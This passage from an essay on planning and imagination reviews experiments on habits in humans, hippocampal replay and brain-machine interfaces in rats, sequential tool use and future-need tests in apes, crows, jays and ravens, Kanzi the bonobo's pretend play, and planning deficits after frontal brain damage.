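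Breaking the causal link has worked no better. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people to press keys for coins. During training, pressing paid 60% of the time and waiting paid nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still paid 60% of the time but waiting paid 90%, so ΔP was −0.3. In the first of three experiments, 50 people had 24 two-minute training blocks with one key and six with another. They pressed in about 90% of one-second windows before the test, but during it in only 38% for the heavily trained key and 36% for the other. The later experiments also found no effect of overtraining.

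People do have habits, so the most likely explanation for the failures is that people in a laboratory have time to override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people made habitual responses when they had to answer very fast and goal-directed ones when they had more time. Passing an outcome test is therefore compatible with having a strong habit, because the test shows only that knowledge of the outcome controlled the response on that occasion.

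### A rat's island

A lightly trained rat that presses less for spoiled food is acting for an outcome, which Thorndike's theory did not allow. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, suggests that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for action that are tied to a particular context. The rat fits this description well. It learned what the lever does by pressing it and what the food is worth by eating it, and the test requires it to combine those two facts in the same cage. The rat doesn't have to use a lever as a means to something in another domain, so it can pass by planning a single press.

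## A rat in a maze: brain activity that runs ahead of the animal

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. Some of the rats always found food at the end. Others found none for ten days and kept making wrong turns. Food appeared for these rats on the eleventh day, and by the next day they made about as few errors as the rats that had found food all along. They must have learned the layout while exploring without a reward, which is hard to explain if learning consists of rewards strengthening responses. Tolman later called this kind of knowledge a cognitive map.

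A rat that learns the map of a maze without food, and uses it as soon as food appears, isn't necessarily looking ahead. It could be using a successor representation, the stored summary of where its actions usually lead. Tolman was also interested in how rats stop at a junction and look back and forth before choosing a path. Psychologists named this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try the paths without walking down them. Rats do it most while they are still learning, less once they know the way, and more again if the experimenter changes the rules.

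The psychologist Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought", because having a map doesn't by itself make a rat turn left. In *On the use of cognitive maps*, Johnson (2008) answers this by treating the map as the model in model-based choice. But nobody can tell from a rat's behaviour at a junction whether it is choosing this way. A rat that looks both ways may be simulating both paths or just getting a better view of them, so researchers turned to recording rats' brain activity.

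### Reading a path from place cells

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. Researchers first let a rat explore and note how fast each cell fires in each place. They can then work backwards from the firing to the place. If cell *i* fires at an average rate of *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) spikes a second at place *x*, and produces *n*<sub>*i*</sub> spikes in a window of τ seconds, a standard decoder gives

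P(*x* | spikes) ∝ Π *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)<sup>*n*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> × exp(−τ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)).

This assumes that the cells fire independently and that every place is equally likely before any spikes are counted. Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second at the junction and once a second in the left arm, while another does the reverse. The total rate is the same in both places, so the exponential term makes no difference. If the second cell fires once and the first stays silent, the left arm is 20 times as likely as the junction. If the rat is sitting at the junction at the time, its brain is probably representing somewhere else. With dozens of cells and successive windows of a few hundredths of a second, the decoded places can form a path.

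Such paths occur in two brain states. When a rat is moving or attentive, its hippocampus produces a rhythm called theta, with roughly eight waves a second, and the decoded place often runs ahead of the rat within a single wave. When the rat rests or sleeps, its hippocampus produces short bursts of much faster waves, called sharp-wave ripples. The paths in these bursts are called replay because many of them repeat journeys the rat has made.

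A recording might show that brain activity represents places where the rat isn't, that it represents the path the rat is about to take, or that it causes the rat's choice. To pass the look-ahead test, the activity must represent places where the rat isn't and affect its choice. It doesn't have to match the path the rat takes, because a rat that compares two arms of the maze has to represent the one it rejects. A match also isn't enough to pass the test, because the hippocampus could be reflecting a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

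### Sweeps, alternation and remembered goals

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish published brain recordings from three rats at maze junctions, and Johnson's dissertation describes the recordings in full. In one maze, a rat that took a wrong turn at the last of four junctions had to walk more than three metres before it could try again. In another, a tone signalled which arm would have food. When the rats paused at the critical junction, the position decoded from their brain activity swept down one arm and then the other. A sweep lasted about 0.15 seconds on average, and sweeps took up about 9% of the rats' time there.

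The sweeps mostly went ahead of the rat, not behind it, and covered one arm at a time, so they weren't just general imprecision in the decoding. They also occurred when a rat had taken the wrong arm and didn't hear the sound it expected near the food. The decoded position then moved both towards the feeder and back towards the other arm. We would expect this of a rat considering its options, although the data came from only four sessions.

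Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that rats don't have to pause for their brain activity to run ahead of them. Their rats had to alternate between the left and right arms of a forked maze with no signal to guide them. As the rats approached the fork, sometimes at a run, hippocampal activity could switch between representing one arm and the other on successive theta waves, each lasting about an eighth of a second. This switching continued for at least four waves in 141 stretches, 93 of which were individually unlikely to be due to chance. Single cells were also more likely to skip every other wave when the rats were approaching the fork than when they were returning from it.

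The activity didn't reliably predict which arm the rat would choose. This is consistent with the rat comparing the arms, but it would be a serious problem for a claim that the activity represents the path the rat is about to take. On either interpretation, the rat could enter only one arm at a time, so some of the activity represented a place it was not about to visit.

The best evidence for a match with the coming path comes from Pfeiffer and Foster's *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013). They put four rats in a square arena, two metres across, with 36 wells. Each rat had to find liquid chocolate in an unknown well, then go to a "home" well that always had some, then search again. The home well moved each day, so the rats had to learn a new goal. The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once and decoded 2,028 paths from the cells' activity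 while the rats were still. Each path lasted about a tenth of a second and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. All 2,028 passed a test against shuffled data, which was used to estimate how often such paths would appear by chance.

Decoded paths that began away from home ended at home more often than anywhere else, and they matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the decoded path tended to go there. The match also held in the first 19 trials of each day, when every combination of starting point and home was new. A rat that only repeated old journeys couldn't have produced these paths, so they are better evidence of a model than anything in the lever experiments. The arena had no obstacles, so most routes could be nearly straight. In 2022 John Widloski and Foster added barriers that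 they moved between sessions, and the replayed paths went around them.

Some activity that seems to represent a destination may represent only the route. In *Hippocampal CA1 place cells encode intended destination on a maze* (2007), 46% of the place fields in one group of cells had firing rates that depended on which box the rat was heading for. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* used a maze with two routes to the same goal and found that the cells fired differently depending on the route. More recently, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reported that sequences in the three seconds before animals set off differed according to the destination. A planner needs to represent both how to get somewhere and what is there. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish found in 2009 that some cells in the ventral striatum that fire when a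 rat receives food also fire at junctions, which may be how a rat's brain represents the value of an arm of the maze.

### Moving an object by representing a place

These recordings leave open whether rats can control what their brain activity represents. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested this by rewarding rats for the activity itself. Each rat first ran on a ball to move through a virtual arena, collecting rewards at a marked goal that kept changing place. After about 40 minutes, the researchers had enough data to train a decoder that estimated the rat's position from its hippocampal activity ten times a second. They then disconnected the ball from the virtual arena.

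In the first task, the display moved the rat to whatever place its hippocampus represented, so the rat could reach the goal only by producing the activity that represented the goal's location. Trials took 15 seconds on average, compared with 7 when the rats ran, though the decoding added a few seconds. The same movements would have taken much longer to reach randomly placed goals. The rats were free to run on the ball, and often did, but in 10 of the 161 trials they reached the goal while keeping still.

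In the second, which the researchers called the Jedi task, the rat stayed in the middle of the arena and its brain activity moved an object. The rat earned a reward for as long as the object was at the goal. The researchers found 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which the rat didn't move the ball, the longest lasting 44 seconds. In 34 of them, the rat brought the object to the goal or held it there.

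Three rats succeeded at both tasks and a fourth failed at both. The successful sessions came between a rat's second and ninth, so the rats probably did not learn from scratch, by trial and error, which firing patterns earned a reward. A simpler explanation is that they used the map they already had. They could see the goal, which may have helped them produce the right pattern, but *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports that rats also learned to increase how often they represented a distant, unmarked place that the experimenters had chosen.

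This is strong evidence that rats can represent an absent place to get a reward, which is close to imagination in the sense used here. The activity brought the reward only because the researchers had connected it to the display, so the result isn't evidence that rats plan this way in an ordinary maze. The activity also lasted seconds, whereas replay takes about a tenth of a second, and the rats did just as well when the researchers removed the replay-like bursts from the data. Lai and colleagues say nobody knows whether rats can control replay.

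### What replay is for

Replay could be useful without guiding the next choice. *Awake replay*, a review, finds only marginal evidence that rats use replay to decide where to go. It argues instead that replay lets a resting rat learn from simulated experience and marks certain memories for priority during sleep. This would help explain why replay often comes just after a reward and represents the path that led there, and why it continues in sleep, when the rat has no choice to make. Planning explains these facts less easily.

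An experiment with four rats in an eight-armed maze compared the two views directly. One arm gave a large reward until the rat had collected it between 4 and 15 times. Then the large reward moved to a different arm, and the rat had to search for it. The rats had to wait before each choice, so they had time to plan. If they used replay for planning, it should have favoured the arm they were about to visit. During searches, it slightly favoured that arm in two rats but not in the other two. In all four rats, it favoured the arm that had previously given the large reward. That arm accounted for about 20% of the replays of distant places, compared with about 12.5% expected by chance. This continued even after the rats had found the new arm and were returning to it reliably.

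This is a serious challenge to the planning view, but it may not contradict Pfeiffer and Foster. Their rats had to find a new route on almost every trip home. The rats in the eight-armed maze knew the way to every arm and only had to remember which one was good, so they had little reason to plan a route.

*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* is similarly hard to interpret. Rats saw food in a part of a maze that they couldn't enter, and while they rested, their place cells fired in sequences that corresponded to that part. A reviewer pointed out that the sequences ran backwards as often as forwards, which is odd if the sequences represented a path the rats wanted to take.

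If replay only updates stored scores, it is still a kind of look-ahead, but it happens before the choice. Suppose a resting rat replays a run down the left arm to food, which raises its score for turning left. An hour later the rat turns left because of that score, without representing the arm, much as the grandmaster plays a memorised opening.

### Whether the activity causes the choice

Researchers can interrupt ripples with a pulse of electricity as soon as they detect one. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues did this in awake rats learning to alternate between the outer arms of a three-armed maze. It impaired the rats' choice of outer arm, which required remembering where they had just been, but not their return to the centre. A later team interrupted ripples during three other memory tasks and concluded that rats don't need them for short-term memory, though a reviewer questioned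 whether anything in the tasks required ripples. The method also interrupts replays regardless of which path they represent, so even a clear deficit wouldn't show whether the rat had lost a plan or a memory.

Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, interfered with the theta sequences instead. While rats were running, they used light to activate certain neurons in the septum, a region connected to the hippocampus. Individual place cells kept their place fields, and replay during rest was normal, but the order in which the cells fired within a theta wave was disrupted. The rats then had trouble learning the harder part of an alternation task. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a causal test of the activity that Kay's team recorded. However, the stimulation also weakened the theta rhythm overall.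 The rats' difficulty also persisted after the stimulation stopped, so they may have failed to learn the rule rather than been unable to look ahead at the fork.

Rats with a damaged hippocampus also made more errors in the 2007 destination study when the experimenters reversed the reward locations. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* found that animals without a working hippocampus could still take new routes to a goal that did not move. The hippocampus may therefore matter most when the goal changes, as it did every day for Pfeiffer and Foster's rats.

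The decision may also depend on other brain areas. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* found that activity in both regions predicted a rat's turn while it was still on the path shared by both routes. Another team recorded through the full depth of the medial prefrontal cortex and could also predict the turn from activity there. The effect of ripples on those neurons didn't seem to be the main reason the prediction worked.

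A more direct method is to change what the activity represents. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to switch on a few chosen place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. This biased what the mice did in a memory task, which shows that place cells can influence behaviour. But the mice may have acted as if they were already at the place those cells represent. None of these experiments redirected a sweep from one arm to the other to see whether the animal followed.

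Rats clearly meet one requirement of the look-ahead test, since they represent places they have not yet reached. The evidence that these representations affect their choices is weaker. But devaluation experiments have shown that rats can act on what they know about an outcome, so it seems more likely than not that they sometimes choose a path by looking ahead.

### Whether rats look ahead about anything except places

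*Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* interprets activity like the alternation at the fork as a sign that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general. *Thinking about possibilities* concludes more narrowly that fairly simple mammalian brains can represent two alternatives in the animal's immediate surroundings. The narrower conclusion fits the rat experiments better. Kay's team found the same alternation between opposite directions of travel as between the two arms, but both are spatial.

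In *Rhythmic coordination and ensemble dynamics in the hippocampal-prefrontal network*, rats sniffed an odour that signalled which way to turn. Brain activity during the sniff predicted the rat's choice, and the same pattern lasted for the first fifth of the track. The activity linked a smell to a place, but the experimenters had trained the rats to make that link, so the result doesn't pass the cross-domain test. The human hippocampus does seem to represent future steps in tasks that aren't about places. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* found signs of later steps in hippocampal activity while people worked through learned sequences of animals.

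In *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024) found no convincing rodent tasks that test planning for a future need, although they accept evidence of such planning in great apes and some birds. They suggest that rodents would need so much training on the existing tasks that they could pass by learned association, and that rodents may be too impulsive to show whatever foresight they have.

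## Apes, jays and ravens: planning for later needs, and pretending

Around 1970 the zoologist Jürgen Döhl gave a chimpanzee called Julia a puzzle made of locked, transparent boxes. Each box needed its own distinctive key, which lay inside another locked box. One chain of boxes led to food and another to an empty box. Julia could take only one of two starting keys, and the arrangement changed from trial to trial, so repeating an earlier choice didn't help. She learned to choose the right key even when the food was five boxes away.

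Julia could have done this by backward chaining. She would start at the box with the food, see which key it needed, find the box that held that key, and continue until she reached one of the two keys on offer. She could also have worked forwards from each of those two keys to see which led to the food. We can't tell from her choices which direction she used, but she must have followed a chain before taking a key, because guessing would have been right only half the time. She could see into every box, so she didn't have to remember anything out of sight, but she had to know what each key would do before she used it.

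She had been trained in several stages, and Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call think it unclear whether she would have succeeded otherwise (*Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, 2012). In an earlier study she had used a magnet to pull a metal ring through mazes, and had learned to study a maze for up to 75 seconds before her first move. After 2,215 trials she did about as well as biology students who were new to the task, according to Völter and Call's *Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* (2014).

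Most experiments with other apes have found less foresight. A chimpanzee called Ai had learned to touch three numerals on a screen in order. When the experimenters swapped the second and third just after she touched the first, she slowed down and made more mistakes, so she had probably already chosen her second move. When another team swapped numerals later in the sequence, their chimpanzees did as well as usual. Völter and Call therefore gave 12 untrained apes a vertical maze in which they had to steer food down past traps set in 24 different arrangements. The younger apes planned up to two steps beyond the current move, as five-year-old children did, while four-year-old children planned one step ahead.

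Apes may fail such tests because they can't resist going straight for the food. Tecwyn et al. (2013) gave orangutans and bonobos a box of rotating paddles. The apes did badly when they had to turn other paddles before the one holding the food, but most managed suitable sequences when they could start with that paddle. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, found that children and adults also struggled when they had to pick the two tools they needed before using either.

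### Whether birds can do it

In 2007, Yudkowsky cited Julia's boxes as evidence that backward chaining isn't limited to humans. He added that, as far as he knew, only primates could do this.

In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) found that these crows, which use stick tools in the wild, could use up to three tools in sequence, each to reach a longer one and the last to reach the food. But the crows sometimes fished for longer tools when there was no food to get, so they may have found getting a long tool rewarding in itself. When Martin-Ordas and colleagues gave apes the same problem, the apes also preferred the longest tool, even when the food was close. They became more selective once the longest tool was harder to get, and some then used five tools in sequence.

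In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) made it harder to proceed one step at a time by putting the parts of the problem in separate compartments, so that a crow could see only one at a time. In one version, the food sat on a platform that would collapse if the crow dropped a stone on it. A second compartment had a tube containing a stone, and a third had a tube containing a stick, which was no use for the platform. The crow started with a short stick and had to fetch the stone. In later trials, the researchers counted it as an error if a crow carried its tool to a compartment, looked in and left, so the crow had to decide before it set off.

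Four of the 11 crows that began with this version reached 16 correct trials out of 20 after no more than five errors. A second experiment added trials in which the crow started with a stone and could get the food immediately. Half of the eight crows learned to do this without fetching a useless tool first. One crow, Saturn, had got all 20 trials right when the task was to fetch the stone, but failed this experiment. In a third experiment, both compartments held the same tool, and the crow had to remember which compartment it could open. Three crows got 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 when they started with a stick, but none reached that standard within 20 trials when they started with a stone. The crows had also been slow in earlier training, averaging about 31 errors at one stage.

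Parrots can manage longer sequences, though these may require less planning. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, gave ten Goffin's cockatoos a box with five interlocking locks, and one opened it without training or a demonstration. Each lock blocked the next, so a bird would eventually get in if it kept working on whatever moved. When the researchers rearranged or disabled some locks, most birds adjusted sensibly, which is better evidence that they understood what each lock did.

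Yudkowsky's remark is therefore out of date if he meant that only primates can plan a chain of steps. But the crows' chains were much shorter than Julia's, and none of these birds had to choose between two long chains at the start.

### Planning for a need the animal doesn't have yet

Julia wanted food when she chose her key. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees during the First World War, thought that their plans never went beyond what they wanted at the time. Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler later developed this idea into the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that only humans can anticipate a need or drive they don't currently have, as someone does when they shop for dinner right after a large lunch.

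An animal could fit this hypothesis and still be a consequentialist, because it could forecast the results of its actions accurately but always value them according to its present needs. Chimpanzees that carry stones a long way to crack nuts don't refute the hypothesis, because they may be hungry throughout the journey. Animals that fatten up before hibernating don't refute it either, since they do this even before their first winter and so needn't be imagining it.

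The psychologist Endel Tulving, who had studied an amnesic man unable to imagine his own future, proposed a test based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, but she can't eat any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the "spoon test", an animal must get something now that it will need later. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, point out that Tulving wanted the need to arise in a different place or context, so that the animal couldn't just respond to what was in front of it.

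In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave a version of this test to five bonobos and five orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and gave each ape five minutes with two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, before moving it to a waiting room. An hour later the ape could return, but it could use the apparatus only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes did this more often than the researchers' baseline for chance. Two also succeeded after a 14-hour overnight wait, and later experiments showed that apes didn't need to see the apparatus when they chose.

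This looks like taking a spoon to bed, but the tool had brought the apes food many times during training, so they might have carried it around because they had come to value it. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule this out by giving apes food for returning with the tool when there was no apparatus to use it on. The apes did worse, which suggests that the link between tool and food wasn't enough to explain why they carried it. But *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* notes that the apes in such studies took no care to keep their tools safe and often lost them. It describes an orangutan that hung a tool up, which is more like what one would expect from an animal that knew it would need the tool again.

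Tests with tokens have had mixed results. In 2008 Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck found that chimpanzees saved tools but failed to save objects that they could later exchange with a person for food. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a later study, reports that chimpanzees and orangutans did save tokens, though its authors accepted that past rewards could explain which objects the apes chose. None of these studies showed that the apes were preparing for a hunger they didn't yet feel, because an ape may want a treat at any time.

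### Jays that store breakfast

Jays hide food and come back for it later, so researchers can test their planning without teaching them to use tools. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues kept eight western scrub-jays in cages with three connected rooms. Over six days, each jay spent its mornings shut in one of the two end rooms, alternating between one that provided breakfast and one that didn't. In the evenings the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. Then, one evening, the experimenters gave them whole pine nuts and places to hide them in both end rooms. The jays stored an average of 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

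The jays hadn't been able to store food there before, so they couldn't have learned from the results. In a second experiment, they always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. They tended to store each food in the room where they didn't get it for breakfast.

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who had argued that imagining the future is uniquely human, thought the jays might just prefer to spread each kind of food around. A rule like "store food where you have been hungry" would be enough to explain the first experiment. Evolution could have given jays such a rule because it tends to work, and the jays could follow it without thinking about tomorrow's breakfast. If so, they would be pseudo-consequentialists about storing food.

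Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly in the same year. Jays that have eaten their fill of one food prefer a different one for a while. The researchers let some jays fill up on one food before storing, and on a second food before recovering what they had stored. It made sense for these jays to store the first food, which they didn't want at the time but would want later. On the first trial, they stored more of the food they currently wanted. After recovering their stores once, they switched to storing the food they would want at the next recovery.

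This is evidence against the hypothesis, since the jays acted against their present appetite. It is less clear that they forecast a future appetite, because they switched only after they had come back to the wrong food. Lucy Cheke and Clayton later reported that Eurasian jays could store the right foods for two different occasions. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, count such results as evidence of planning but also describe criticisms of them, a failed replication, and failures by rats and macaques in tests of future need.

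*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) discusses the result that is hardest to reconcile with Raby's interpretation. In 2021 a team in Canada repeated the breakfast experiment with Canada jays, which depend on stored food to survive the winter. They stored more food in the room that usually had food, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. The species may differ, but nobody predicted that the one living in the harsher climate would plan less.

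Piero Amodio and colleagues, also in 2021, tested Eurasian jays in an experiment where planning predicted different choices from a rule of storing food where it had been scarce. The jays' choices matched neither prediction. In both experiments, the best explanation of where they put the food was that they spread it evenly. Together, these failures make the breakfast result much weaker evidence that jays plan than it seemed in 2007. The failures leave Correia's result largely intact, because it doesn't depend on birds choosing between rooms.

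### Ravens and the associative explanation

Even if jays do plan what to store, they might have evolved an ability that works only for storing food. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested ravens on tool use and bartering, which wild ravens aren't known to do. Five ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to release food. With the box gone, the experimenters offered each raven a tray with the stone and three other objects, then brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens usually picked the stone. They also learned to exchange a particular token for food, and then picked the token when a person would trade with them later. They still did well after a 17-hour wait, and they often passed up a small treat on the tray for the object that would get them a better one.

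Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the stone and the token had brought the ravens food many times before the test, while the other objects never had. A raven could therefore choose correctly just by taking the most valuable object. Robert Hampton made a similar criticism of both the raven and ape studies, because he thought researchers had overinterpreted the animals' behaviour.

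In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind tested this objection by simulating the raven and ape experiments. His simulated animals couldn't represent the future. They used a learning rule from *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, in which an object gains value from whatever tends to follow it. In simplified form, this works like the scores for the cat's pounces and the rat's levers. Suppose each experience moves an object's value a tenth of the way towards the value of what follows, and food is worth 1. After the stone has led to food 20 times, its value is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.88. The other objects are still worth 0, and a small treat might be worth 0.3. The raven therefore takes the stone, whether the box will return in 15 minutes, in 17 hours or not at all.

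An animal can also learn to wait under this rule. If waiting leads to something that already has value, waiting becomes valuable too, so what looks like self-control can come from past rewards. Lind's simulations reproduced the main results of both studies and the difference between them. The success of ravens and apes in these experiments is therefore poor evidence of planning, though the simulations don't establish that the animals learn this way.

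Children can also pass the spoon test this way. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which children saw a problem and later chose between two objects. Both objects had been rewarding, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem.

Boeckle and colleagues, a group that included both defenders and critics of animal planning, among them Suddendorf, designed a test that crows couldn't pass by relying only on how much they valued each object. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They also learned a routine in which they saw the tube with food in it, chose from a tray five minutes later, and returned to the tube ten minutes after that. In the test, they saw either the platform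 or the dispenser instead. The tray held all three tools, plus a ball and a piece of apple, and the right choice depended on which apparatus they had seen. If the crows had chosen what had been rewarded in the routine, they should have taken the stick.

Only four of the nine crows completed the training. One chose correctly on nine of ten trials, two on seven and one on three. Guessing would average two. A single stored value per object can't explain how well the top three did.

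A crow could still succeed by remembering the last apparatus it had seen and taking the tool that went with it, without thinking about going back. The researchers suggest checking this by removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that was planning should then take the apple. This would be an outcome test, because the tool would no longer lead to food. Until someone runs that test, these crows are the best evidence from a spoon test that a nonhuman animal plans for a particular future event. But the experiment doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the crows presumably wanted meat the whole time.

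### Kanzi's tea party

Most of these experiments try to infer what an animal imagines from what it prepares for. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) studied imagination without requiring the animal to prepare for anything. Kanzi, who was 43, had learned to communicate with hundreds of symbols and could point in response to spoken questions.

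In the first experiment, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups. She then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug and asked, "Where's the juice?" On 34 of 50 trials, Kanzi pointed to the cup that still had pretend juice in it. In another experiment, the experimenter pretended to put a grape in each of two jars and then to empty one of them. Kanzi chose the correct jar on 31 of 45 trials. In either experiment, guessing would produce a score this high less than 1% of the time. Kanzi got no reward for correct answers on these trials, so he couldn't have learned the answers from them.

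He might have thought the cup really contained juice. To check, the researchers let him choose between a cup of real juice and one they had pretended to fill, and he chose the real juice on 14 of 18 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). This is good evidence that he could tell them apart. It doesn't rule out as well the possibility that he thought the empty-looking cup might have something in it, because even an ape who believed that should prefer juice he could see.

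Kanzi had learned in training to point to the container with something in it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), Juan Carlos Gómez suggests that when Kanzi then had to choose between two that looked empty, he may have picked the one that nobody had tipped out, just in case. Mongabay reports that Daniel Povinelli wondered whether Kanzi was responding to a simpler cue, such as which cup the experimenter had touched last. She pretended to fill both cups and then to empty one, so avoiding the last cup she touched would also produce the right answer. A version in which she then pretended to refill that cup would help, because Kanzi would have to count the last cup she touched as full.

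Nobody can try this with Kanzi, who died in March 2025. He was also unusual. Miquel Llorente, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, compares him to a human genius, who shows what a species is capable of but not what its average member does. Kanzi's training may have made him better at answering questions about pretend juice, or it may have given him the ability to imagine it in the first place. The experiment also tested only whether he could follow the experimenter's pretending, not whether he would start it himself. There are anecdotes of apes starting such games, including young chimpanzees that carry sticks like babies and one that seemed to drag imaginary blocks along the floor.

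If Kanzi did follow the pretence, he kept track of something that wasn't there, updated his idea of where it was when the experimenter pretended to pour it away, and didn't confuse it with the real thing. A planner needs to do all of this to consider an action without taking it. But Kanzi didn't have to choose an action for its result, and pointing to the right cup got him nothing to drink. Bastos and Krupenye suggest that apes could use the same ability to simulate possible futures, which is plausible but needs its own test.

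### Tools, tokens and stones

Kabadayi and Osvath took the ravens' success with both tools and tokens as a sign of general planning rather than a special ability to store food. That success would be good evidence against a special ability if the associative explanation were wrong. Even then, it wouldn't pass the cross-domain test, which requires a single plan with steps in different domains. The ravens learned separately that the stone got food out of a box and that the token got food from a person, and they never had to combine the two by exchanging a token for a stone.

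Skill with tools doesn't seem to make an animal good at other tasks. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that it is uncertain whether New Caledonian crows have exceptional abilities apart from their skill with tools. It also reports that woodpecker finches that use tools did no better than those that don't on physical problems that didn't involve tools.

An animal may have a general ability that it doesn't use in a laboratory. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give the example of gibbons, which did badly at raking in food with a stick until researchers put the equipment at shoulder height. Gibbons' hands are poorly suited to picking things up off the ground.

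The best-known case of planning for something other than food is a male chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo. From 1997 he collected stones from the moat around his enclosure and piled them on the side facing the visitors' area, hours before he threw them at visitors. The next year he started breaking off pieces of concrete to add to the piles. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* explains that Osvath, who reported the case, stresses that the chimpanzee was calm while he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. If he was preparing for a mood he wasn't in, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is false. However, this is one animal, and nobody recorded how the habit began. He may have thrown stones that happened to be lying around, found this rewarding and come to value piles of stones. Throwing things is also a normal part of chimpanzee displays, so the plan didn't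 combine previously separate domains.

Suddendorf still sees a large gap between people and other animals. In Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*, he says people "can simulate virtually any event" and then judge how likely and desirable it is, whereas scrub-jays can't. Corballis, who had made the case for human uniqueness with him, later accepted that some animals can travel mentally in time. They could both be right, since an animal might be able to imagine tomorrow's food but little else.

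Two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, may have come closest to joining domains. In 1978 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that one chimpanzee would see food hidden in a container that needed a particular tool, such as a key or a wrench, while the other had the tools in the next room. The first asked for the right tool by pressing a symbol on a keyboard, the second handed it through a window, and they shared the food. This plan runs from a symbol to another chimpanzee's action, then to a tool and then to food. But people had already taught both chimpanzees to ask for tools with symbols, so they already knew how the symbols and tools were connected and only had to use that knowledge with a new partner.

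## People: planning across domains, and whether it needs mental images

Someone giving a dinner party has to think about money, cooking, train times and which of her friends have fallen out. Nobody disputes that people can combine all of these in a single plan, so they are the best subjects for studying what cross-domain planning depends on. One method is to study people who lack some other ability, because if they still plan well, planning doesn't require that ability.

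### Frontal damage and the errands test

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with injuries to the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on a range of tests for frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess then gave them two tests closer to ordinary life. In the Multiple Errands Test, they had to do simple jobs in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf, while spending as little as possible. In the Six Elements Test, they had to divide their time between six easy tasks. Shallice and Cipolotti report in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought* that the patients had the rules on a card in front of them, but nothing told them when to switch tasks.

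All three patients had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as causes. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. For example, most people who mean to post a letter after buying bread will sometimes remember without seeing a postbox, but on this account these patients would not.

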